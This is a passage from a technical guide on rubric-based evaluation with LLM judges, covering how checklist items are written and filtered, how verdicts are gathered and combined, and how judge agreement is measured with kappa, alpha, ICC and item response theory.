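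Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated lists directly with the human ones. Five generation methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human items, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human item. The researchers call the unmatched items hallucinations, but some may be sensible requirements that the annotators left out or the reviewer removed.

Specialist tasks require even more from the writer. For *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with experts to design or validate a checklist for each of 11 kinds of task, such as summarizing legal cases or writing clinical notes. The checklist for legal summaries took more than ten hours of expert effort. The researchers concluded that models could not yet write criteria of this quality, but their conclusion predates the current models.

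Their results also show why an item should specify the correct content, not just the topic. Models' answers covered more than 67% of the required aspects, but the best model's average score for matching the experts' content was only 26.8%. For example, the item "Does the summary state the remedy sought?" would pass a summary that names the wrong remedy, so the judge needs the correct remedy for comparison.

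Experts don't have to write every list from scratch. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that a small model wrote items closer to human ones when they first gave it human-written items for similar prompts.

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Terra answer 105 HealthBench questions, then edit each answer to satisfy every item on a model-written list. If that list were a good substitute for the one physicians wrote, the edited answers should also have satisfied more of the physicians' items.

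Editing the answers to satisfy the model-written items mostly did not make them satisfy more of the physicians' items. With items from Claude Opus 5, the edited answers satisfied 11% of the physicians' items they had previously failed. With items from two other models, the gain was not distinguishable from zero. But when GPT-5.6-Terra edited the answers to fail the model-written items, they lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' items they had previously satisfied.

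Some of this contrast is unsurprising, since an answer that fails every item on a sensible list will be bad by almost any standard. But editing for one item at a time gave a similar result. Of the model-written items that an answer initially failed, 82% to 87% could individually be satisfied without satisfying any more physician items. Of those it initially satisfied, 47% to 57% could individually be made to fail without failing any more physician items.

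Model-written items therefore seem better at detecting when an answer gets worse than when it improves, at least for strong answers to medical questions. Editing answers to satisfy the physicians' items barely raised scores on the model-written ones either, so the model-written items aren't necessarily wrong. The two lists seem to cover different things beyond the basics. A developer who sees a gain on model-written items should check it against expert items on a sample of prompts.

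The physicians' lists also contained overlapping items. For 53% of the items that an answer satisfied, changing the answer to fail that item also made it fail at least one other item on the same list.

### Splitting broad items and filtering the results

Poor checklist items can make a judge less accurate than having no checklist. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% without a checklist and 42.9% with items it had written from the prompt alone.

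Random noise would pull accuracy toward 50%, not below it. Ties may be part of the explanation, because an answer wins only if its score is strictly higher, and general items that both answers satisfy produce no winner.

Shen and colleagues' remedy has four steps:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, and proposes items.
2. If more than two of the sample answers satisfy an item, the model splits it into narrower ones.
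3. A filter removes items that favor an answer from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over one from GPT-4o, and items that largely repeat others.
4. The cycle continues until the filter has rejected more than 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench, the average checklist grew from 7.4 items to about 20. The results below use GPT-4o as the judge. PPE is a larger test with about 10,200 human preferences.

| Checklist | JudgeBench | PPE |
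|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| After splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| The same, with less weight on overlapping items | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Most of the recovery on JudgeBench came from the sample answers, which added 23.9 points. Splitting and filtering added another 3.2 points, which could be chance with only 350 pairs. On PPE, splitting and filtering added 6.5 points, which is much less likely to be chance.

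The source of the sample answers also mattered. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0% when half of the answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell to 57.4% when all of them came from GPT-4o itself.

Prompt-only items don't always lower a judge's accuracy. All seven judges in RubricBench did better with their own items than with none. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Structure to Validity* that prompt-only items lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on JudgeBench from 63.1% to 58.6%, but raised the larger Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 77.1% to 80.6% in a similar test. Developers should compare their judge's accuracy with and without the checklist.

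Shen and colleagues' mathematical model shows why repetition matters. Suppose each of m equally weighted items gives the same slight indication of which answer is better, and the errors of any two items have a correlation of ρ. The list is then worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. With ρ = 0.5, seven items are worth 1.75 independent ones, and 20 are worth only 1.9. A longer list helps little if its items tend to make the same mistakes.

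### Choosing items by how they behave

A writer can also try candidate items on sample answers and keep those that work best. Qian and colleagues used six answers of varying quality and two judges. They gave each candidate set of items the score

U = D − V − 0.10R − 0.02(n − 1)

- **D** measures discrimination: how much an item's scores vary from one answer to another, averaged over the items.
- **V** measures disagreement: how much the two judges' scores vary for the same item and answer.
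- **R** measures overlap: the share of item pairs whose scores across the six answers have a correlation above 0.90.
- **n** is the number of items, so longer sets lose a little.

Qian and colleagues scored items on a five-point scale, but discrimination is easiest to see with yes/no verdicts. If a share p of the answers satisfies an item, the variance of the verdicts is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers satisfy the item and zero when all or none do.

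Six answers are too few to measure well how much two checklist items overlap. If three of the six answers satisfy each item, there are 20 possible patterns of verdicts, so two unrelated items will have the same pattern 5% of the time. A list of 12 such items contains 66 pairs, and about three of them would look like duplicates by chance. Someone should read both items in a matching pair before deleting either one.

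The researchers tested this selection on 750 pairs from RubricBench, with and without first removing items that were irrelevant, unclear or otherwise invalid.

| How items were chosen | Discrimination | Disagreement between judges | Invalid items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for good items | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0% | 48.4% |
| Behavior on sample answers | 0.545 | 0.251 | 17.8% | 49.0% |
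| Validity check, then behavior | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0% | 49.9% |

Selecting revisions on behavior alone gave the best discrimination and agreement, but more than a sixth of those selected were invalid. An item such as "Does the answer use headings?" may separate answers sharply and get the same verdict from every judge, even if the user never wanted headings. The three methods' accuracies are all close to chance and differ too little to show which method is best.

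Tests of the full system that Qian and colleagues built give stronger support for checking validity. They removed one component at a time on four benchmarks, and on all four, accuracy fell more without the validity check than without the selection based on sample answers. On one set of chat prompts, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 50.4% without the validity check and to 58.1% without the selection.

Selecting items by how well they separate answers can also remove essential ones. If all six sample tours of Lisbon end at a restaurant, the lunch item has zero variance and looks useless. But if a new training method makes the model leave out lunch, only that item will detect the omission. Prosa's filter for trivial items carries the same risk. A developer who wants to detect losses as well as gains should keep a valid, essential item even when every current answer satisfies it.

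Developers should also use one set of answers to choose items and another to compare training methods. If they keep the items on which the new model happened to do better, it will score higher on the final list even if the training did nothing.

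## Judging the items and combining the verdicts

After settling on the items, a developer must decide how to present them to the judge, what kind of verdict to ask for, and how to combine the verdicts into a score. The first two choices can change the cost of judging many times over, often with little effect on accuracy. The rule for combining verdicts adds no cost, but it can change which model wins.

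### One item per call or the whole list

A judge can assess each item in a separate call or the whole list in one call. Separate calls should keep one verdict from influencing the next, a form of halo effect, but the judge has to reread the answer for each item.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods on 5,003 human-labeled verdicts from seven benchmarks, divided into nine sets. The largest set was ELLIPSE, which contains essays by learners of English. The judges were three fast, low-priced models from 2026. The table shows how each single change to the basic method of one item per call affected each judge's cost and accuracy.

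| Change | Judge | Cost | Accuracy, in points | Accuracy without ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one call | GPT-5.6 Luna | × 0.55 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | × 0.56 | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | × 0.64 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| High reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Luna | × 1.25 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | × 2.08 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | × 1.12 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
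| The same company's higher-priced model | GPT-5.6 Terra | × 8.0 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | × 3.0 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | × 3.5 | +3.4 | +1.5 |

Judging one item per call took 4.9 times as many requests as judging whole lists, but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna or Gemini as the judge. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, including its reasoning, and the judge has to work through every item either way. The extra cost was higher for longer lists. With Gemini, separate calls cost 1.3 times as much on HealthBench, which has about two criteria per answer, and 2.5 times as much on a set with ten.

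Whole-list judging changed accuracy significantly in only two of the 27 combinations of judge and set, after correction for the number of tests. Luna and Gemini were each about 6 points more accurate on the ELLIPSE essays when they saw the whole rubric. Both had been marking the essays too low, and the whole rubric made them a little less strict. This change in strictness matters less when comparing two models.

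Switching methods changed individual verdicts more than it changed accuracy. Luna's verdicts differed between the two methods 24% of the time. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency, because Luna also changed 14% of its verdicts when it judged a sample of whole lists twice. A developer comparing two models should still judge both by the same method.

Older judges handled whole lists much worse. On InFoBench, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking of responses matched people's with a tau of 0.464 when it answered each yes/no question in a separate call, but only 0.167 when it answered them all at once. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.445 and 0.166. The low values given earlier for yes/no questions came from the whole-list format, so most of the apparent advantage of overall ratings (0.536 and 0.470) was due to putting every question in one call. In that format, both models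 heavily favoured "yes".

The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested reason before they answer, which probably helps them avoid mixing up the items. Also, one study counted correct verdicts, while the other compared orderings based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no". With a current reasoning model, judging the whole list at once is a sensible default if a sample of separate calls gives similar results. With a small or older judge, separate calls are worth the money.

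### Yes/no or graded verdicts

A graded verdict can give partial credit, which a yes/no verdict can't. But each level needs a description, and *RubriX* (2026) points out that an ordinary judge model has to reprocess all the descriptions for every judgment. The judge also has to decide where one level ends and the next begins.

Vague boundaries between levels seem to cause much of the disagreement. ELLIPSE's five grammar levels differ only in the quantity of errors, which is described as "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no". The three judge models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study matched the human label for grammar at most 19% of the time, while individual human raters matched their colleagues 50% of the time. The cohesion levels mention features a reader can point to, such as transitional words. For cohesion, the judges matched the human label 36% to 45% of the time, and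 human raters matched their colleagues 45% of the time. The raters had been trained on learners' essays, so they knew how many errors counted as "some". The researchers didn't test rewritten levels, but describing visible features is an easy precaution.

The numbers on the scale also affect the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. The table gives results for five of these scales on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with explicit constraints.

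| Scale | Mean score | Scores more than 10 points away from those on the 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 83.2 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 81.4 | 20.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 82.5 | 24.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 77.2 | 32.2% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 77.6 | 36.4% |

Across six benchmarks and all the scales, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points. Some of this movement would probably occur if GPT-5-mini scored the same answers twice on one scale. The familiar scales all differ from the 0–5 scale by similar amounts, which fits that explanation, but the odd ranges show a further effect. Scores can move much more on ranges that end just above a whole number. In a separate test, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. If a judge gave a perfect answer 7 on that scale, the answer would lose 20 points after conversion.

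The study shows that scores from different scales aren't interchangeable. The 1.8-point difference between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales could be mistaken for a small training gain. The study doesn't show whether yes/no verdicts are steadier, because none of its 13 scales was a plain yes/no.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise with three verdicts: absent (0), partly present (1) and clearly present (2). The judge goes through a fixed checklist and has to cite evidence from the text. Each trait's score is its points divided by the maximum, so three items with verdicts of 2, 1 and 0 give 3/6, or 0.5. The method takes more tokens than asking for one overall score but fewer than making a separate call for each trait.

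### Reference answers, examples and explanations

In FLASK, removing the reference answer worsened the judge's scoring more than any other change to its instructions. However, each prompt needs its own reference, and if the judge scores each item in a separate call, it has to read the reference again every time. A reference helps most with items about content and helps little with an item about word count.

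Judge models can catch some factual errors without a reference. In one case from Rao and Callison-Burch, two of three human raters called an answer "entirely accurate" although it claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. All three judge models spotted the false claim. Relying on a judge's own knowledge instead of a reference is riskier for specialist or recent facts.

Scored examples helped when they matched the task. Huynh and colleagues judged each item in a separate call, with extra context and three sample essays of high, medium and low quality. GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice was 0.439 with the whole list in one call, 0.452 with separate calls alone, and 0.554 with the context and examples added, so the additions accounted for most of the gain. Llama benefited less, and on some items it did worse than with separate calls alone.

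On InFoBench, the same kind of edit added almost nothing to separate calls. GPT-4o rose from 0.464 to 0.471, and Llama fell from 0.445 to 0.426. The examples came from other instructions, which had different checklist questions. Examples are therefore better suited to a skill rubric reused across many prompts than to a checklist written for one prompt.

Asking for reasons before the verdict improved FLASK's scores, but newer evidence is less encouraging. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, five judge models graded HealthBench criteria. With the official grading instructions, which ask for an explanation first, the macro-F1 of their majority verdict was 0.062 lower than when they applied the physicians' criteria directly. The two sets of instructions may differ in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the drop. Written reasons still help a person check why an item failed.

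### Cheap judges, strong judges and decision models

Spending more on the judge improved accuracy only slightly in Rao and Callison-Burch's study. High reasoning effort changed overall accuracy by at most half a point. Terra cost eight times as much as Luna, and most of its advantage came from the essays. However, the more expensive Google and DeepSeek models were older than the cheaper ones, and the researchers didn't test any company's flagship model. A stronger judge can matter more on other tasks, such as the ASQA test described earlier, where Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly more accurate than Gemini Flash Lite.

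The study's main purpose was to test decision models, a much cheaper kind of judge. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, so it gives no reasons. It handles all the criteria for an answer in one request. Rao and Callison-Burch tested TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Each produced the full set of verdicts for about 6 cents, compared with $1.84 for Luna and $20.59 for Gemini. Jev took 29 seconds, and Luna took 14 minutes.

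The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label on five of the nine sets, with the language models judging one item per call.

| Set | Verdict | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | Yes/no | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| HealthBench | Yes/no | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| ELLIPSE | 5 levels | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
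| HelpSteer2 | 5 levels | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 3–4 levels | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |

Each decision model was compared with three language models on nine sets, for 27 comparisons. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. For the Decider, those counts were eight and five. Many of the remaining comparisons were too uncertain to show that the judges were equally good. Still, a decision model looks like a reasonable first choice for yes/no items on a tight budget.

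On HelpSteer2, always guessing the most common level of each attribute would match 60.0% of the labels. All three language models and Jev matched fewer, and the difference was significant for all but Gemini. The Decider matched 63.1%, which was not significantly better than guessing, and its training data had included HelpSteer2 labels.

A constant guess still wouldn't make a better judge. It was chosen by looking at the labels, and it could never detect an improvement because it gives every answer the same scores. Its chance-corrected agreement with the labels is zero, while Jev and the language models reached 0.58 to 0.69 on verbosity, but at most 0.33 on correctness, coherence and complexity. Agreement on correctness was low partly because the correctness labels follow overall helpfulness almost exactly, while the judges were told to check facts. The result is a good reason to report a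 constant guess's accuracy alongside any judge's.

Combining judges helped little because they often made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its error 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. A developer can save money by keeping the decision model's confident verdicts and sending only the doubtful ones to a language model. With the low-priced language models, this approach was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Taking the median verdict of the three language models never significantly beat the best single judge.

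### Ways of combining the verdicts

Suppose two models answer the same two prompts. The first prompt has ten items and the second has two.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Second prompt | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **Pooling all items** | **75%** | 67% |
| **Averaging per prompt** | 45% | **80%** |
| **Requiring every item** | 0% | **50%** |

Pooling, the rule behind DRFR, divides the total number of passes by the total number of items, which gives 9/12 for X and 8/12 for Y. Averaging takes the mean of the prompts' percentages, which gives (90 + 0)/2 = 45% for X and (60 + 100)/2 = 80% for Y. Requiring every item counts only answers that pass all their items, and only Y's answer to the second prompt does.

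The first two rules disagree because they give the first prompt different weights. If its weight is w, X scores 0.9w and Y scores 0.6w + (1 − w). X wins only if w is above 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Pooling sets w to 10/12, or about 0.83, while averaging sets it to 0.5.

Averaging per-prompt scores is usually better than pooling all the items when comparing models across users' requests. A prompt may have ten items rather than two only because its writer split the requirements more finely, and that shouldn't make its user count five times as much. Pooling makes more sense for a narrow question, such as what share of all the stated length limits a model respects.

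Requiring a response to pass every item suits tasks where one failure makes the answer useless, such as producing a data file that another program has to read. It also exaggerates some gains and hides others. If a model passes each item 90% of the time, and the items are independent, it will pass every item on 35% of ten-item lists. At 95% per item, it will do so on 60%, so a 5-point gain per item becomes a 25-point gain in the score. But a model that improves from passing three items out of ten to passing nine gets no credit for the improvement.

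Weights can change the winner on a single prompt. Suppose one of the ten items on the first prompt is a safety warning worth 5 points, and the others are worth 1 point each. If the warning is the one item X missed, X gets 9/14, or 64%. Y included the warning but missed four minor items, so it gets 10/14, or 71%. In HealthBench, physicians set such weights by judgment.

Hong and colleagues instead fit the weights to 200 texts that people have scored. On student essays, with GPT-4o as judge, this raised chance-corrected agreement with human scores to 0.712, from 0.443 for a single overall score. The overall score was not fitted to human scores, but Hong and colleagues report that further tests show fitting doesn't explain the whole gain. Fitted weights are good for predicting human scores but risky for studying a training method. If length limits barely affected people's scores in the sample,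 an item about length will get almost no weight, and a large improvement in following length limits will barely change the combined score.

Huynh and colleagues compared essays using Pareto dominance, a rule that needs no weights. One essay beats another only if it scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. No choice of positive weights could reverse such a win, but if each essay scores better than the other on some criterion, neither wins.

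The share of satisfied items also won't reproduce people's overall ratings. The InFoBench experts scored the same answers both ways, and the two rankings had a tau of only 0.534. Ties explain some of the gap, but the experts probably also weighed some requirements more heavily than others.

Missing verdicts also need a rule. In Rao and Callison-Burch's yes/no sets, the software recorded a "no" when a request to DeepSeek failed. This happened only three times, but a developer with an unreliable connection could mistake technical failures for bad answers.

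### When one mistake fails several items

Adding up verdicts works best when each item tests something separate. Chen and colleagues' definition of a rubric says its criteria should be "mutually independent units". The items in real checklists often overlap, as the physicians' items did in Skalnes and colleagues' test.

Suppose the first prompt in the example asks for a report on a company's finances, and model Y copies the wrong revenue figure. Y then fails the four items that check the revenue, its growth since last year, the profit margin and the company's rank among its competitors. This one mistake gives Y a score of 6 out of 10, the same as a model that made four separate mistakes, each failing one item.

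If the developer merges the four linked items into one, the list has seven items. Y passes six of them. X also passes six, whichever item it originally failed, as long as the merged item requires all four parts to be correct. The pooled scores become 6/9 for X and 8/9 for Y, so Y now wins 89% to 67% under the rule that had favored X.

Linked items also make scores noisier. If four items always pass or fail together, the standard deviation of their total is twice what it would be if they were independent. A training method that happens to prevent one copying error will seem to have improved four things.

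Merging the items is the simplest repair, but if a model gets the revenue right and the margin wrong, the merged item doesn't show which part failed. The developer can instead keep the four items and give each a quarter of a point. The developer can also give credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier wrong number, as mathematics teachers do. For the item on growth, the judge would then check whether the model calculated growth correctly from the revenue it stated.

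Skipping the later items whenever the first one fails is less safe. Suppose Y gets the revenue wrong and the judge skips the other three linked items. Y then passes six of the remaining seven items, or 86%. A model that got the revenue right but the other three wrong would pass only seven of ten, or 70%, even though its report was less flawed.

Items sometimes fail together because of the judge rather than the answer. A judge that reads the whole list may notice the wrong revenue figure and mark down unrelated items, such as whether the report has a summary. Judging the failed items again in separate calls can help tell the two cases apart. If the summary item now passes, the first verdict probably wasn't based on the summary.

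## Checking that the verdicts repeat

If grading the same answers twice gives different verdicts, a developer can't tell a small training gain from random variation in the judging. Measuring agreement between two gradings by the same judge model, between two different judge models, between a judge model and a person, and between two people can help find the source of the variation.

### Working out Cohen's kappa

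The formula for Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 86.

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes** | 83 | 7 |
| **Judge A fails** | 7 | 3 |

If both judges assigned their 90 passes at random, they would both pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. If each judge had passed 50 items and they had still agreed on 86, kappa would be 0.72.

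The low value reflects a real problem. The two judges each marked ten items as failed, with only three in common, so a developer looking for failures would get a very different list from each judge.

When one verdict dominates, some researchers use statistics other than kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. In the example above, PABAK is 0.72 and AC1 is 0.83. But for yes/no verdicts PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement (pₒ), and neither PABAK nor AC1 shows that the judges agree on only three failures.

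Calculating agreement separately for failures and passes is more informative. Agreement is 2 × 3 / (10 + 10) = 0.30 for failures and 2 × 83 / (90 + 90) = 0.92 for passes. Macro-F1, the measure OpenAI used to check HealthBench's grader, is the average of these two F1 scores.

### The same judge twice

Current judges can be very consistent on well-written items. For *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of 510 items, and the average kappa between pairs of runs was 0.983. The verdicts differed on about four items, which could still matter because an answer to this type of task passes only if it satisfies every item.

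The wording of the items seems to affect consistency. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by the weaker Qwen3-32B, five times each. Its five verdicts were not all the same for 2% of Sonnet's items and 9% of Qwen's. Some of that gap may be chance, since there were so few items.

Small inconsistencies matter most when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, repeated each judgment ten times with GPT-4o Mini. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

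Perfect agreement between repeats can also be weak evidence that a judge is reliable. Developers often set a judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero, and it then tends to return the same verdict every time. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, recommends rewording the judge's instructions while keeping the answers and the checklist the same, to test whether the verdicts depend on one particular phrasing. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, though. In Zhu's simulations of a judge that always repeats its verdict for a given wording, the average reliability was 0.865, but 90% of the individual estimates fell between 0.667 and 0.988.

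Averaging several runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent mistake. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that averaging made scores more stable but not more accurate.

### Other judges and people

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared three judge models on 1,306 verdicts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.739 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 0.746 between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.837 between Gemini and GPT-5.4. They advise developers to compare coding models only using the same version of the same judge.

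Judge models sometimes agree with one another more than people do. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with requests that violate research integrity, kappa was 0.942 between two judge models and 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of human annotators. The judge models may have applied the rubric more consistently or made the same mistakes. Either could also explain why Prosa's three judges agreed on most items.

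Comparing the judge with people helps only if the people are also compared with one another. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, includes both comparisons. Two reviewers and the judge model Sabiá-4 gave verdicts on the same 200 criteria.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer and second reviewer | 94.5% | 0.820 |
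| First reviewer and Sabiá-4 | 89.5% | 0.690 |
| Second reviewer and Sabiá-4 | 87.0% | 0.640 |

The two reviewers disagreed with each other on 11 criteria, while Sabiá-4 disagreed with one of them on 21 and with the other on 26. *BenGER* and Santos and colleagues both treat the agreement between people as the judge's ceiling, and Sabiá-4 is clearly below it. This ceiling applies to agreement with one person. A judge can agree more often with the majority of several people, because one person's mistakes have less effect on a majority.

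The kappa of 0.69 is based on only 200 verdicts. If these were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.56 to 0.82, but they come from only 55 answers to 11 questions, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The researchers also refined the judge's instructions by studying its disagreements with human annotations. If those annotations overlapped with the 200 verdicts, the judge would probably do worse on new answers.

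Most of Sabiá-4's errors were passing answers that the reviewers had failed. Santos and colleagues consider this leniency preferable to strictness for a benchmark that ranks models. It is a drawback for testing a training method, because if the judge passes an answer that lacks a fact, the score won't rise when the model starts to include it.

Kappa between people and judge models was higher in SWE Atlas. On 200 gradings, it was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. Three experts had reviewed the benchmark's items, and the researchers removed any that at least two experts considered invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. This probably made the remaining items easier to judge.

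### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Cohen's kappa compares only two judges. Krippendorff's alpha covers any number of judges, even when some verdicts are missing. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two judges who each passed 90 items, alpha is 0.23, almost the same as kappa. On graded scales, alpha can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, as weighted kappa does.

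A panel's overall agreement score can hide a pair of judges who agree less than the others. In *RECOM* (2026), a benchmark of answers to Reddit questions, three judges reached an alpha of 0.853 on faithfulness, but the weighted kappas of the individual pairs ranged from 0.796 to 0.880. Alpha, like kappa, can also be misleadingly low when one verdict dominates. *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, found that a few scattered disagreements on rarely met criteria can push alpha below zero.

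A high alpha doesn't prove that a rating scale works, either. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. On the question about violence, alpha was 0.758, but the scale's five levels didn't work in order. According to the fitted model, at least one level was never the most likely choice for any comment, however mild or hateful. Merging levels may fix such a scale.

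For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, uses a version that measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers:

ICC = answer variance / (answer variance + judge variance + leftover variance)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, this ICC falls when one judge is stricter than another. The judge in the first section that scored all four answers one point too low had a correlation of 1 with people's scores, but an ICC of 0.77.

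### When the answers get nearly the same score

Lin used the ICC to test how much scoring guidance a judge needs. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded every answer as a share of full marks. The table groups the questions by the guidance the exam boards published.

| Published guidance | ICC | Average gap between highest and lowest judge | Standard deviation between answers |
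|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a reference answer | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| One criterion with two levels | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.276 |
| One criterion with three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Two or more criteria | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.233 |

The ICC was only 0.466 on the questions with little guidance because the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark. The gap between the highest and lowest judge was about the same as on the questions with detailed criteria, so the low ICC doesn't show that judges disagree more when they have little guidance. A noise variance of about 0.002 roughly reproduces both results. With detailed criteria, the answers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.221, which gives an ICC of 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.002), or 0.96. With little guidance, the standard deviation was 0.043, which gives 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.002), or 0.47.

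The judges also regraded answers to these questions more consistently than answers to any other group of questions. As Lin points out, a judge that gives every answer 0.85 is very stable, but its scores contain no information about which answer is better. A developer can detect such a judge by having it grade an empty answer and a correct one. In Lin's main test, the empty answer scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 0.990.

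The questions with little guidance were mostly essays, which may have been similar in quality. Lin therefore removed guidance from twelve of the other questions and had the judges grade the same answers again. The ICC was 0.880 with the full guidance, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. Without the official answer, scores also rose by an average of 0.074. This matches FLASK's finding that reference answers help judges more than anything else in their instructions. The result may not apply to open-ended requests, which often have no official answer. Even with detailed criteria, Lin's judges barely distinguished between the essays.

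Zhu found a similar problem with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently a checklist's items rank answers. Zhu constructed 180 short science answers so that the correct verdict on every item of their ten-item checklists was known, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so even a perfect judge would have looked unreliable by this measure. In simulations with the judge's measured error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A low reliability coefficient may therefore come from the choice of answers rather than from the judge.

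### Separating the judge from the item

An answer may fail an item because the answer is poor, the item is hard to satisfy or the judge is strict. Item response theory, which test designers developed to separate students' ability from the difficulty of exam questions, can estimate these effects separately. For a yes/no item, the version that Sachdeva and Boudol use becomes

log(chance of a pass / chance of a fail) = answer quality − item difficulty − judge strictness

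If quality is 2, difficulty is 1 and strictness is 0, the answer has a 73% chance of passing. Raising either difficulty or strictness by 1 lowers the chance to 50%, and a single verdict can't show which is responsible. The model can separate the two effects when several judges grade the same items, because a strict judge fails more answers on every item, while a difficult item gets more fails from every judge.

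A strict judge can still be consistent, so the sign of unreliability is verdicts that the model can't predict. A judge whose verdicts often differ from the predictions across many items is probably inconsistent. If many judges' verdicts differ from the predictions on the same item, the item's wording may be ambiguous.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply the theory to one judge at a time. Each judge scores the same answers with four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some synonyms. The four versions play the part of exam questions. In their model,

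P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − bₖ)))

where q is the quality of the answer, which stays the same for all four versions. The other two parameters can differ between versions: a is how sharply the scores separate good answers from bad ones, and bₖ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or more.

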